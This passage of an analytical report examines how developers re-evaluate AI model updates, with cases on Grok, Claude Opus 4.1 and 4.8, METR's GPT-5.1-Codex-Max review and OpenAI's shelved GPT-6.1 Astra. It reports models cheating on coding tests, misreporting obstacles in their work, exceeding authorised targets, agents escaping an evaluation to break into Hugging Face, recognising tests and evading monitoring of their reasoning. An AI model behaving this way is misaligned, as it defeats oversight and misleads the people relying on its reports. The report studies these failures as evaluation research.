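Earlier in 2025, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and xAI had blamed an employee who changed the prompt without permission. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company then promised to prevent unauthorised changes, monitor Grok constantly and publish the system prompt. Preventing unauthorised changes does not stop an approved update from breaking the product, and xAI described the July change simply as an update. Constant monitoring should have helped whatever the cause, yet the code stayed in use for 16 hours. Afterwards, xAI removed the old code,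 restructured the system and again promised to publish the prompt.

### Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8

In August 2025, about three months after releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic released Opus 4.1 and chose a lighter re-check. Anthropic's policy then called for a full assessment after fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of improvements. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the update had reached neither threshold, so the policy required no further testing, but Anthropic still ran a set of automated tests.

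The developer left out everything that needed human participants, including expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous work. It also skipped one of its two suites of AI research tasks, a survey of its own staff, new tests by government partners, and any test that earlier models had saturated. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
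|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to requests that break Anthropic's rules | 97.27% | 98.76% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Score on creative biology questions, from 0 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Hard programming problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Rate of cheating on programming tasks that tempt models to cheat | 9% | 12% |

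To test behaviour, an AI auditor held 1,160 simulated conversations with each model. Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4, but showed slightly more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic also tested for blackmail, using versions from the training process that were extremely similar, but not identical, to the released models.

Opus 4.1 kept Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 protections, which Opus 4 already had as a precaution, so the tests had to show only that the update was still below the next threshold, Level 4. On four of six computational biology tasks, Opus 4.1 scored below the level at which outside experts would start to worry. The other two scores were less reassuring because they were above that level, but Opus 4 had also exceeded it on those tasks.

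The hacking result is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only 35 challenges. Anthropic did test generously, counting a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. If Opus 4.1 solved every challenge that Opus 4 had solved and two more, the rise is 5.7 points, and the formula for paired results puts its upper bound at roughly 12 points. If the same net gain includes some challenges that only Opus 4 solved, the bound is higher. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking, so there was no fixed limit to compare this result against. A deeper evaluation could have reduced the uncertainty, and trials with people might have revealed help that automated tests don't measure. Nothing in the results suggests that either would have changed the decision.

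Anthropic also found a mistake in its original evaluation of Opus 4 when it re-tested the model alongside Opus 4.1. One test gives models impossible programming tasks and tells them not to cheat. Anthropic had published a cheating rate of 5% for Opus 4, but the correct figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 cheated on 18% of the tasks, so comparing it with the published figure would have suggested that cheating had more than tripled. Anthropic (2025) corrected the original system card in September.

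In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, the blogger thezvi agreed that there had to be some threshold for full testing, because nobody would want a hypothetical version 4.0.1 to require it. By the next year, even Anthropic's incremental releases came with long reports. The one for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, had 244 pages, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*.

Anthropic had compared Opus 4.1 with its direct predecessor, but it compared Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, whose risks it had already assessed. It tested Opus 4.8 for risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and serious misalignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, so the company published no new Risk Report.

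This can work because a model that is weaker than an acceptable one in every dangerous skill poses no greater risk from those skills under the same conditions of use. But that condition is hard to meet, as *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out. Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons, one on evading the checks that companies make on DNA orders and one on predicting the behaviour of RNA. Those two results could be chance, so they don't prove Anthropic wrong, but Anthropic needed to show that the gains were too small to matter. Opus 4.8 had also become less resistant to attacks when operating a computer, and comparing capabilities can't settle whether that was acceptable.

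Anthropic made a similar comparison two months later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model as not more capable "overall" than Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable model for general use. A model that is not more capable overall can still be better at one dangerous task.

### METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR had two weeks in November 2025 to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from OpenAI. As an outside evaluator, it knew less than OpenAI about how the model differed from GPT-5, which METR had tested that summer. METR therefore asked whether its conclusions about GPT-5 still applied.

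The earlier evaluation had covered two dangers, an AI system that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold and one that can acquire computing resources and keep running without human help. METR found that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to either. It counted development as "incremental" only if the improvement was no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 and there were no important changes to the model's design or what it could access.

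GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fitted that description. Its time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was only 25 minutes longer than GPT-5's, in line with the trend of previous years. METR then extended the trend to April 2026 and, even on a pessimistic reading, projected a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes. It used 20 hours as a cautious upper limit and judged that models at that level would still be too unreliable to pose either danger.

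METR also found a flaw in its own definition of "incremental". If the word refers to how much a model improves, an evaluator has to measure the new model before knowing whether the old conclusion covers it. METR said it would define such predictions by calendar time or computing power in future. Its new forecast covered six months, provided OpenAI made no exceptional breakthrough or jump in computing power.

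The argument also relied on several assurances from OpenAI, which METR did not verify:

- OpenAI had not suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
- The measured abilities fitted the increase in training compute, and OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results.
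- OpenAI wasn't relying on the model for critical safety work, and people oversaw any security-critical tasks it did.

If either of the first two was false, METR's tests could have badly underestimated the model. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

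METR tested how much its other choices affected the result. Counting cheating as success raised the time horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes, and leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Doing both gave 5 hours 15 minutes, with a range of 2 to 17.4 hours. Removing the faulty tasks raised GPT-5's result by the same proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models did not change, even though both scores had been too low. The model's time horizon fell to less than an hour when it used OpenAI's own Codex scaffold instead of METR's.

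On 12 November, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing. METR collected its main results after the warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. A two-day re-check can be repeated after such a warning, but a full evaluation would have had to restart with almost no time left.

Other tests gave conflicting results on how much the model had improved. In hacking, the security company Irregular found it broadly similar to GPT-5 and unable to solve hard challenges, but it did much better than GPT-5 on all three of OpenAI's internal tests, according to the commentary *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*. A developer that used only the outside test would have concluded that little had changed. METR's conclusion didn't cover hacking, biology or the model's alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* says the company kept GPT-5's biology safeguards because it was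 treating the new model as "High" in biology too.

The forecast has held up fairly well. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists GPT-5.6 Sol as the next OpenAI model with an evaluation report after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The Sol report came out in June 2026, seven months after the previous one and a month after the period the forecast was meant to cover. Sol's 11.3 hours under METR's standard rule was still below the pessimistic figure for April, though its cheating made that measurement unreliable.

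### OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did very well at staying within its instructions. That July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

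OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model had not accurately reported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

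Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing. The two changes may be related, because a model that is more persistent in getting around obstacles may also be more persistent in getting around limits on its permissions. Jain said the balance is difficult to get right. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, but which two is not public. Most of these details come from the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting and don't include scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was.

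OpenAI had restarted a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. It didn't name the version, but if GPT-6.1 Astra came from that run, it had a good deal of new training. A test of ability alone would still have supported the release, and so would assuming that a step from 6 to 6.1 is a small change.

Models with the same version number can also have very different results. In October, OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within its task and to be honest about its limitations and what had blocked its work. But the comparison OpenAI reported was with GPT-5.6 Terra, so the result doesn't establish that GPT-6.1 Terra behaved as well as GPT-6 Astra.

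Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving version 6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so an update with a small change in version number crossed a capability threshold. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's main safety findings. The new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests.

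Leaving out obstacles is close to one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers it in a separate section called "blocker deception". The fault may have been much milder in version 6.2. To judge whether OpenAI applied the same standard both times, an outsider would need the scores of all three versions and the increase OpenAI would tolerate.

OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last version it had released. A comparison with the shelved model could have made the same fault look like an improvement. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Both findings weaken the evidence that its behaviour was otherwise about the same.

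### Shallow tests and wrong tests

Only two of the five main cases, GPT-4o and Grok, led to a public failure, and shallow testing was not the main problem in either.

| Case | Main change | Decision | Main weakness in the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Further training with a new reward | Released, then withdrawn | No test for sycophancy, and managers overruled the testers' doubts |
| Grok | Instructions and the code around the model | Released, then removed | Checks that didn't catch the effect of extremist posts |
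| Claude Opus 4.1 | An incremental update to the model | Released after a re-check | Too few hacking tasks to rule out a moderate gain |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | A new model, judged incremental | Found low-risk for two dangers | Reliance on assurances that METR had not verified |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A new version of the model | Shelved | Unclear, because the scores aren't public |

The GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra cases are the most useful to compare because OpenAI faced a similar choice in each. Both models were better than their predecessors on measures that matter to customers, but behaved worse. In 2025, the evidence against release was a few testers' feeling that something was off. In 2026, OpenAI had evaluations that measured the problem, and it acted on them. It was also under far more scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, so better testing may not fully explain why it acted.

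Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's replies is a clearer case of testing that was not deep enough, because more of the same kind of testing eventually revealed the problem.

However, these cases are a poor guide to how often shallow tests fail. Millions of people can notice within hours that a chatbot is flattering them or praising Hitler. But if a re-check misses a gain in a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, ordinary users are unlikely to notice, and the developer may learn of it only from a later evaluation or from an attack.
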